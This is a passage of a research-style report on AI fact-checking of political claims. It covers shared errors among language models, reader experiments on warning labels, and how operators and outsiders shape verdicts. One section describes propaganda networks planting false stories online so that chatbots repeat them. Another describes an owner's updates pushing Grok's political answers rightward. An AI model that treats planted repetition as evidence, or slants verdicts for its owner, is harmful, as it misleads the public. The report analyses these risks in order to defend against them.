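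The same researchers found that, on one set of multiple-choice questions, pairs drawn from 71 models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both were wrong, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

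Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, convert the overlap into an effective number of judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

where n is the number of models and r is the average correlation between their errors. Each model saw pairs of answers and had to pick the one that people had marked as better. The table gives results on 400 pairs.

| Models | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of majority vote |
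|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six leading models and the five small ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

Three of the best models from rival companies provide about as much independent evidence as 1.4 independent judges, and their majority vote is about one point more accurate than they are on average. Adding weaker models provides more independent evidence, but on these pairs it made the majority vote less accurate than that of the three strong models alone.

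The error correlation for the strongest models may be too high. Models with 92% accuracy disagree with the human labels on only about 32 of 400 pairs. If a third of the labels on those 32 pairs were wrong, all three models could be right and the analysis would count their answers as shared errors. Hossain and colleagues found that adding wrong labels hardly changed the result for the small models, but those models make so many mistakes that a few wrong labels matter less.

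*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for people. This figure deserves caution because events that surprise everyone raise it. Two forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors even if they had learned from entirely different sources.

The closest test to political fact-checking is *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, which gave small open models the same evidence on 300 real claims. In one set-up, some models proposed findings for and against a claim, and another audited each finding without being told which side it was meant to support. Using an auditor from a different model family did not make the verdicts more accurate or more independent of those a single model gave alone. Asking one model five times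 and taking a vote raised its score from 186 correct verdicts to 196, about the same gain as replacing its verdicts with those from the multi-model procedure. These models are far weaker than the commercial ones, and a second system that ran its own search, instead of reading the same evidence, might add more. Still, a newsroom that pays a second AI company to confirm the first one's verdicts will probably get less reassurance than it expects.

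### False material planted for models to find

Outsiders can also influence verdicts without controlling any model. A propagandist who publishes the same false story on many websites may get it into search results or training data, and a model that counts repetition as evidence can treat one source as dozens. Propagandists have more to gain when many products use the same model, because the same story may produce wrong verdicts in all of them.

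The most studied example is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian sites that published millions of articles in 2024, though few people read them. NewsGuard tested ten chatbots in early 2025 and reported that they repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. A later study in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* found much lower rates, with four chatbots repeating false claims in 5% of their answers and referring to the network in 8%. The study attributed the references mostly to a lack of better sources on obscure subjects, not to successful manipulation of the models.

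The two tests used different questions, and NewsGuard chose claims that the network was known to spread, so neither figure is a general error rate. The explanation based on missing sources implies that the danger is greatest just after an event or on a subject that reliable outlets ignore, when a false story has little competition from accurate coverage. A system can count copied articles as one source and decline to give a verdict when all the evidence comes from sites with no history of reliable reporting. If fact-checkers lose funding and publish less, more subjects will lack a good source.

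### Chatbots that contradict their owners

The philosopher Dan Williams is more hopeful about chatbots. He argues that they spread information in line with expert opinion even when their owners might prefer something else, and that competition between models disperses authority.

There is good evidence for the first part. Grok has often contradicted Musk in public. It rated posts by Republicans inaccurate more often than posts by Democrats, even though its owner campaigned for Trump and its fact-checking audience leaned Republican. The commercial reasons are also plausible. People who use a model for medicine, law or engineering need accurate answers, and it is hard to make a model unreliable on vaccines without damaging its answers about other drugs. The events of July 2025 suggest that clumsy attempts to change a model's politics can go wrong quickly and visibly.

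*The New York Times* put the same political questions to successive versions of Grok and reported that by 11 July 2025 updates had pushed more than half of the answers to the right. An owner may not be able to make a capable model deny well-known facts for long, but most political fact-checks depend on smaller choices, such as which background figures to mention or whether to say "misleading" or "half true". An owner could influence those choices for months without the model producing anything as obvious as praise for Hitler.

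The second part of the argument is weaker, and the first part is one reason why. If models from rival companies all tend towards expert opinion, they will agree when the experts are right and also when the experts are wrong or the models have misread them in the same way. Competition does protect people from an owner who distorts one model, because users can compare it with others. It offers much less protection from mistakes that the models share. And many users don't compare. On X, Grok answers inside the conversation where the question came up, while asking a rival usually takes more effort. (When Grok and Perplexity did rate the same posts, their ratings matched only about half the time, so comparing them can at least reveal that a verdict is doubtful.)

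Chatbots should still be compared with the alternatives, as Williams does. Before chatbots, most people who doubted a post checked nothing, or asked friends who knew no more than they did. A biased or error-prone model that usually repeats sound evidence may improve on that. The case for dispersing control doesn't depend on chatbots being worse than what they replaced.

### Ways to spread control

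Using several models helps most if the operator pays attention to disagreement. In the test on Colombian law, for 98.4% of the questions at least one of the 15 models had the right answer, although the majority vote often missed it. A review screen could therefore show a person the dissenting verdict and its evidence alongside the majority verdict. The operator should count agreement among models as slightly more than one opinion. A different kind of check, such as comparing a number with the official table, is likely to add more than another LLM.

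Cross-viewpoint rating lets outsiders block Community Notes, even those written by X's own AI accounts. Organised groups can try to exploit this. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes, Tow Center speaks to contributors* describes how the account Shadow of Ezra asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to vote against a note on one of its posts. The note lost its helpful status after about a day, though the votes may not have caused the change. The reporters found at least twenty similar requests from that channel and another. X could discount bursts of ratings that follow such appeals. The company still writes the rules, although outsiders can see much of how they work from the data it publishes.

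Open benchmarks let people compare models without relying on the suppliers. Full Fact has a £400,000 grant from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation for the first year of a benchmark that scores accuracy, transparency of sources, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. The charity is well placed to do this, but it now grades the products of a company that used to fund it. Critics could accuse it of leniency while it received the funding and of a grudge after the funding stopped. It can answer them by publishing its questions, the models' answers and its reasons for each grade once the questions are no longer in use. People should also do the final grading, because Kim, Garg and colleagues found that LLM judges overrate models less accurate than themselves by marking shared mistakes as correct.

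Publishing a system's instructions takes little effort and is worth demanding. Reporters could link Grok's behaviour in July 2025 to specific wording because xAI had put the instructions online. But the company then blamed instructions that a separate update had switched on, which shows that published instructions can be incomplete. They also don't show changes to training or to the search index. Outsiders therefore need to keep running the same test claims through the system themselves, whatever the operator publishes.

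Someone other than the operator needs to hear appeals. In the Colombian cartoon case, Meta corrected its mistake only after the Oversight Board stepped in. An outside panel should likewise be able to order corrections to verdicts on political claims. Where a government issues the verdict, only a court is likely to be independent enough.

Contracts and file formats can provide some protection. Full Fact owns its software, so it could keep developing the tools after Google left. ClaimReview is an open standard that any search engine or chatbot can still read, and Bill Adair of Duke University told Poynter that checkers should keep using it so that technology companies aren't the only ones with a database of their work. A newsroom that buys a checking tool can ask for the right to export its claims and verdicts, a way to switch to another model, and enough notice of a shutdown to do both. The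 Arab organisations that lost Full Fact's tools would also have needed their own money to pay for them.

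## How published verdicts affect belief and trust

Whoever controls a verdict has power over the public only if people believe the verdict. Experiments on readers can measure three outcomes: whether they believe the checked claim, how well they tell true claims from false ones, and how much they trust news and institutions in general. A system can improve one outcome and worsen another.

The usual measure of the second outcome is discernment, the share of true claims that people believe minus the share of false ones they believe. Suppose readers believe 70% of true stories and 40% of false ones, and warnings lower these figures to 60% and 25%. Discernment rises from 30 points to 35. But if 95 of every 100 stories they see are true, readers judge about 61 of the 100 correctly after the warnings, down from about 70.

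People are fairly good at telling true news from false news without help. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined results from 67 papers with 194,438 participants in 40 countries. On average, people rated true news as more accurate than false news by over one standard deviation, a large gap. They were more likely to doubt true news than to believe false news, especially when the true news favoured the other side politically. Pfänder and Altay conclude that belief in true news has more room to rise than belief in false news has to fall. However, fact-checkers had already debunked the false items, and vaguer false claims about politics may be harder to spot.

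### An early test with ChatGPT

*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024) tested how readers respond to a chatbot's fact-checks. The study showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines. Half were true, and half favoured Democrats while the other half favoured Republicans. Some participants saw no fact-checks, some saw human ones, some saw answers from ChatGPT 3.5, and some could click to reveal those answers. Half of each group said whether they believed the headlines, and the other half whether they would share them.

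Human fact-checks raised discernment in belief by 18 points, almost entirely because people believed more of the true headlines. When everyone had to see ChatGPT's answers, discernment fell by 4.5 points, which could be due to chance.

The model's accuracy probably explains most of this. ChatGPT correctly judged 18 of the 20 false headlines but only 3 of the 20 true ones. It called 4 true headlines false and was unsure about the other 13. Belief in the 4 mislabelled headlines fell by nearly 13 points. Belief in the false headlines ChatGPT was unsure about rose by 9 points, though there were only two of them. The experiment is therefore better evidence about an old model without web search than about how people respond to AI in general.

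When ChatGPT correctly called a headline false, people who chose to see its answer were 29 points more likely to believe the headline than people who chose not to. This doesn't show that the answers increased belief, because the comparison is largely between different kinds of people. About half the participants opened most of the checks, and the other half opened only a few. Studies of people who ask Grok about posts have the same problem.

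### Named bots and slanted bots

Newer systems change beliefs more reliably. *@Grok Is This True?* also reports a preregistered experiment with 1,592 Americans, in which fact-checks by LLMs made beliefs more accurate by about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. Republicans and Democrats responded differently when they knew that a check came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity.

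*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) tested whether a bot's politics matter when it has no famous name. The researchers built two chatbots on GPT 5.1 with live web search. One searched left-leaning outlets and the other right-leaning outlets, and each was instructed to reflect that side's principles. Participants saw examples of the outlets but were not explicitly told the bot's politics. They rated their trust in eight recent political headlines on a scale of 1 to 5, discussed each with a bot, then rated it again. In the first study, 412 people used both bots, and in the second, 293 people chose one.

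The table gives the average change in trust in the first study, then the second.

| Bot's verdict | True headlines | False headlines |
|---|---:|---:|
| True | +0.93 / +1.09 | +0.45 / +0.27 |
| False | −0.96 / −1.02 | −0.78 / −0.85 |
| Unverifiable | −0.63 / +0.19 | −0.49 / −0.66 |

People's trust in headlines moved towards the bot's verdict, whether the verdict was right or wrong. Calling a true headline "false" lowered trust in it about as much as calling it "true" raised trust. An "unverifiable" verdict usually lowered trust too, but it had no consistent effect on true headlines.

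These figures may overstate the bots' influence, because nobody rated the headlines a second time without talking to a bot. Some participants may also have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. But neither problem easily explains why trust in true headlines rose after one verdict and fell after the other.

The bot's politics made little difference. In the first study, participants did gain less trust in a true headline if both the headline and the bot seemed far from their own politics, but there was no such pattern for false headlines. Politics mattered much more when people chose a bot. The left-leaning bot was picked by 89% of liberals and 75% of moderates, while 64% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. People may therefore end up with different beliefs if competing bots give different verdicts, even if each person would have listened to either bot.

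Grok may divide people more than these bots did because users know its owner. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) gives some support for this. In an experiment with Americans in the winter of 2025–26, some participants read information meant to make ChatGPT seem politically biased. One version included the donations and public statements of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Perceived bias made the model less persuasive. An owner who campaigns for a party may therefore reduce a chatbot's influence on the other party's supporters, even when its verdicts are accurate.

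### Who appears to have written the label

*The effects of different fact-checking interventions on engagement with political misinformation* (Hegemann) compared three sources of fact-checks among Republicans. In September 2025, 1,450 participants used a simulated version of Facebook with 17 posts that endorsed real statements by Donald Trump. Twelve of the statements were misleading and five were true. The experiment randomly added a label from AI, from other users (as in Community Notes) or from fact-checkers, or left the post unlabelled.

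Participants liked, shared or commented on 57.5% of the unlabelled misleading posts. AI labels reduced this by 2.3 percentage points and labels from other users by 2.1. Labels from fact-checkers reduced it by 1.0, which was not statistically significant. Hegemann had predicted that AI labels would be the least effective of the three.

The advantage of AI over fact-checkers was only 1.3 points, but it held in several alternative analyses, unlike the advantage of other users over fact-checkers. Hegemann concludes that fact-checkers' labels didn't influence engagement, which is too strong. The main analysis excluded 241 people who never engaged with any post, and when Hegemann included them, the labels reduced engagement by a statistically significant 1.5 points.

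Engagement is also an imperfect measure of belief, because commenting "this is nonsense" under a misleading post counted as engagement, just as sharing it approvingly did. The experiment included only Republicans, so it can't show whether Democrats would respond differently.

In *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement* (2025), Hegemann suggests that Republicans may see AI as less biased than fact-checkers or other users. The experiment didn't measure this, but the explanation is consistent with Horne's *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024). According to He and colleagues, Horne's study found that, among people with little trust in news organisations, labels attributed to AI reduced trust in content more than labels from other sources. Both experiments used a generic "AI", so a label that names Grok or ChatGPT might lose this advantage with people who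 dislike the company behind it.

Fact-checkers can influence even people who distrust them. *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026) describes a study of more than 14,000 Americans by Cameron Martel and David Rand. Warning labels cut belief in false headlines by nearly 28% and willingness to share them by about 25%. Among people with low trust in fact-checkers, the labels cut sharing by more than 16%. These are relative reductions, so the comparable figure for Hegemann's AI labels is about 4%. The two studies measured different behaviour, and people may be harder to dissuade from liking a post that supports their own president.

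### Missing labels and recall

When a platform labels some false posts, readers may assume that the unlabelled ones are true. Researchers call this the implied truth effect. The review *Responses to digital disinformation as part of hybrid threats* explains that a missing warning could mean either that someone checked the post and found it accurate or that nobody has checked it.

A missing mark should reassure readers more when the system's recall is higher. In the report's first hypothetical test, where recall was 80%, only 20 of the 830 unmarked claims were false, or 2.4%, so a missing mark was good evidence that a claim was true. If the system instead caught only 10 of the 100 false claims and marked no true ones, 90 of the 990 unmarked claims would be false, or 9.1%. That is barely below the base rate of 10%, so a reader who treated a missing mark as approval would be misled.

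Labelling some items seems to have a fairly small effect on how people judge the unlabelled ones. In the German experiment *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, participants saw twelve Instagram-style posts, six of which contained images that AI had made or altered. Labels lowered the perceived authenticity of the AI images by about 0.27 standard deviations. They also raised the perceived authenticity of unlabelled images, by about a fifth as much. These labels described how images were made, so the relative sizes of the two effects could differ for verdicts on political claims.

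If they were the same, the average effect on belief in false claims would depend on recall like this:

change in belief = −recall × *d* + (1 − recall) × *d* / 5

where *d* is how much a label reduces belief in a false claim. At a recall of 80%, belief in false claims falls by 0.76*d* on average. At 5%, it rises by 0.14*d*, because nearly all false claims go unlabelled and gain a little credibility. The two effects cancel out at a recall of about 17%. A platform that labels only a few posts probably creates a weaker impression that it has checked the others, so the real break-even point may be lower. Unlabelled true claims gain credibility as well, which is a benefit.

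Fact-checkers seldom publish "true" verdicts, and X never displays notes saying that a post is accurate, so readers can't easily tell whether an unmarked claim has been checked. A newsroom can remedy this by marking the claims it has checked and found accurate, and saying plainly that it hasn't checked the unmarked ones.

### Wrong labels and precision

When a system wrongly labels a true claim false, people can stop believing the claim. This is called the tainted truth effect, a term from memory research. *Misinformation resistance in memory reports of one instance of a repeated event* describes experiments in which participants were warned that an account of an event they had seen was unreliable, then rejected some details that the account had got right. Those warnings covered the whole account, whereas a wrong fact-check labels the true claim itself. The 13-point fall in DeVerna and colleagues'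 experiment and the roughly one-point fall in the table of bot verdicts are both examples of the effect.

Precision determines how often this happens. In the first hypothetical test, the system marked 80 false claims and 90 true ones, a precision of 47%. If each mark lowered trust by as much as a "false" verdict did in He and colleagues' first study, the system would remove about 62 points of trust from false claims (80 × 0.78) and about 86 from true ones (90 × 0.96). With those averages, the marks would remove more trust from false claims than from true ones only if precision exceeded about 55%.

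That is a very low standard, and a newsroom should aim much higher, since a wrong mark can damage someone's reputation. But a system with good test results can still fail to meet it, because false claims are rare in ordinary news. The harm can also differ between political parties. In the earlier two-party example, the checker would discredit 85 of party B's true statements and 70 of party A's, despite having the same error rates for both.

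A chatbot can also make the opposite mistake and endorse a false claim. Glauser notes that Grok and Perplexity rated as true 21 to 28% of the posts that Community Notes had found misleading. In He and colleagues' studies, such endorsements raised trust in false headlines by 0.27 to 0.45 points. The other kind of error shifted trust more, but these endorsements affect people who asked because they had doubts.

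### Doubting true information too

Warnings about falsehoods may also make people suspicious of things nobody has challenged. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Some read two Facebook posts containing fact-checks, media literacy tips or news coverage of misinformation, while a control group did not. Everyone then rated the accuracy of three true statements and two false ones on a four-point scale, and their trust in seven institutions, including journalists, scientists, fact-checkers and the government.

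The study tested fact-checks that emphasised the person who made the false claim and others that emphasised the claim itself. In the United States, person-focused fact-checks lowered belief in false statements by 0.35 points and in true ones by 0.11. Claim-focused fact-checks lowered belief in false statements by about as much, without a significant effect on true ones. In Poland, only claim-focused fact-checks significantly lowered belief in true statements. In Hong Kong, neither kind had a statistically significant effect. Because the American and Polish results differ, the study gives fact-checkers little guidance on which kind to use.

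Both kinds of fact-check improved discernment in the United States, but neither had a significant effect on it in Poland. Most interventions had no effect on trust in institutions in any of the three places. People became more doubtful about particular statements but did not lose trust in journalists or scientists. The trust ratings in the study by He and colleagues were about headlines, so they can't show whether chatbots affect trust in institutions.

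Hoes and colleagues argue that even a small rise in scepticism could do more harm than good, because most people see far more true news than false. Their American results for the first kind of fact-check suggest that, if every statement counts equally, a reader who sees more than about three true statements for each false one would lose more accuracy than they gain. But some beliefs matter more than others, and someone who stops believing in a fake cancer cure may gain much more than they lose by doubting three accurate stories about tax.

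A consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, offers a reply. It accepts that any intervention may cause some general scepticism, but suggests that the way researchers design their studies could produce the effect. For example, people can become more sceptical when a study shows them more false items than true ones. That particular explanation doesn't fit Hoes and colleagues' rating task, which had three true statements and only two false ones. But their participants had just read two posts about misinformation and nothing else, a far higher dose than a normal news feed contains. The result is a reason to measure scepticism, and weak evidence that fact-checking makes the public worse informed overall. (In a later *Author Correction* (2024), the team disclosed funding from Facebook's owner, Meta,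 and one member's commercial affiliation as competing interests.)

Confirming true claims may counter this kind of scepticism, a benefit that newsrooms miss if they publish only debunkings. In DeVerna and colleagues' experiment, nearly all the benefit of human fact-checks came from greater belief in true headlines. The bots in He and colleagues' study raised trust in true headlines slightly more than they lowered it in false ones.

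### Whom people turn to

Few people say they would use a chatbot to check a doubtful story. In its 2025 international survey, the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford University, asked people where they would go to check information they suspected was false. They could give more than one answer. The most common was a trusted news source, at 38%, while 14% named social media and 9% AI chatbots, according to Press Gazette. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, reports that 25% named fact-checking sites.

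Politics affects where people check claims. In the Reuters Institute's *How the public checks information it thinks might be wrong*, people on the right were less likely to name fact-checking sites, official sources or Wikipedia. The largest gap involved the fifth of respondents who couldn't place themselves on the political spectrum. In this group, 29% didn't know where they would check a claim, compared with 13% of everyone surveyed. People with less education were also less likely to name news outlets, official sources or fact-checkers. A newsroom that considers only left and right could overlook readers who use none of these sources.

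About half of respondents in Denmark, Finland and Sweden would turn to news outlets. Fewer would in France, Italy and Spain, where trust in news is lower. Young people were much more likely than older people to use chatbots, social media and other users' comments, but about as likely to name news media and fact-checkers.

By 2026, 10% of people used chatbots for news every week, up from 7% a year earlier. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that 20% trusted the news they got from chatbots, while 37% trusted most news most of the time. Trust was higher among people who use chatbots (44%) than among those who don't (17%). The survey can't show whether users learned that the answers are usually good or whether people who already trusted AI were the ones who started using chatbots. In Britain, only 6% trusted chatbots' answers, Press Gazette reports.

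A third of those who use chatbots for news ask them to judge whether a source is reliable. This use ranks especially high in Hong Kong and Turkey, where the press is less free, and in Hungary and Romania, where trust in news is low. A chatbot could help readers who doubt their local media, but it may have fewer good sources to draw on in these countries.

These surveys didn't ask directly about AI fact-checks, and people don't always do what they say they do. Experiments on whom Americans consider legitimate gave slightly different results. Glauser reports that Martel and colleagues found both Republicans and Democrats preferred expert fact-checkers to ordinary people. But groups of ordinary people could earn as much trust as experts, or more, if they were large, discussed the posts and included equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats. The preference for experts seems to conflict with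 Hegemann's finding that Republicans responded more to AI than to fact-checkers. But people can approve of experts in principle and still ignore the particular organisations they associate with the label "fact-checkers".

### Effects over months

Most of these experiments measured people's reactions within minutes. When Hoes and colleagues surveyed their American participants again a week later, both the lower belief in false claims and the greater scepticism had disappeared. Grady, Ditto and Loftus (2021), in *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted*, likewise found that warnings helped briefly before partisan bias returned, although their study used only three false stories.

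Short-lived effects could still matter if people see verdicts every day. Repeated corrections might add up, or people might get used to labels and stop noticing them. People who catch a chatbot in several mistakes might learn to double-check it, or might decide that nobody can be trusted. An experiment in which people see eight headlines once can't distinguish between these possibilities. The finding that two posts left trust in journalists unchanged is also weak evidence about what would happen on a platform that plans to show thousands.

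Participants also had to look at the verdicts or were shown them without asking. On X, someone has to ask Grok for a verdict, and few other people usually see the reply, so even a large effect on each reader may add up to a small effect on the public. Someone who tags Grok to embarrass an opponent may also react very differently from a paid participant with no stake in the answer.

Effects measured on real platforms tend to be modest. Glauser describes a study of 33 million Facebook users in which adverts reminded people to consider accuracy. Sharing of misinformation fell by 2.6% among users who had shared it before, but the researchers tracked behaviour for only an hour after each advert. The adverts didn't rate any claims, so they are only a rough guide to the effect of verdicts. Another study, of Community Notes in 2026, detected no reduction in misleading posts by users after a note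 had corrected them, though it didn't measure effects on readers.

A platform could learn more about these effects by randomly choosing which users see its AI verdicts and following both groups for several months. It would need to ask about checked claims, unchecked claims and trust in institutions, because users could become better at judging the checked claims but worse at judging others, or lose trust in institutions. It should ask some of the questions weeks after users last saw a verdict, to test whether any effects lasted.

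### Presenting a verdict

Readers tend to follow a verdict even when it is wrong, so the page should make errors easier to notice. A link is a weak safeguard. In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, roughly two in five people who use chatbots for news (4% of all respondents) said they always or often clicked through to the original news source. A better design puts the decisive evidence beside the verdict, such as the row of the official table or the sentence from the court ruling. A fluent explanation isn't a substitute, because incorrect explanations still persuaded people in Si and colleagues' experiment.

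Showing the evidence behind a verdict may also help with readers who dislike the source, because a Democrat who distrusts Grok can still check a figure from the statistics office. Hiding Grok's name would probably reduce the partisan reaction to its verdicts, but readers are entitled to know where they come from.

Uncertain verdicts need careful wording. ChatGPT's unsure answers often began "It is possible that", which some readers may have taken as mild support for a false headline. In the first study by He and colleagues, the label "Unverifiable" made people trust true headlines less. A clearer message would explain why the claim is unresolved and what could settle it: "We can't confirm this yet. The police will publish the figures on Thursday." The page should also distinguish claims that nobody has checked from those that checkers examined and couldn't resolve. None of these experiments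 tested such wording, so a newsroom should try it on readers before adopting it.

Quietly replacing a wrong verdict helps only people who arrive later. Those who saw the original may still believe it, and may have a screenshot, as happened with the false note about the MSNBC video. The operator should keep the old verdict on the page with a clear correction, and notify everyone it can identify who asked for the verdict or shared it. On X, that could mean a new reply from the bot in the same conversation. If the verdict called a true claim false, the correction should say that the claim is true, because "we have withdrawn our rating" would leave readers suspicious of the claim.
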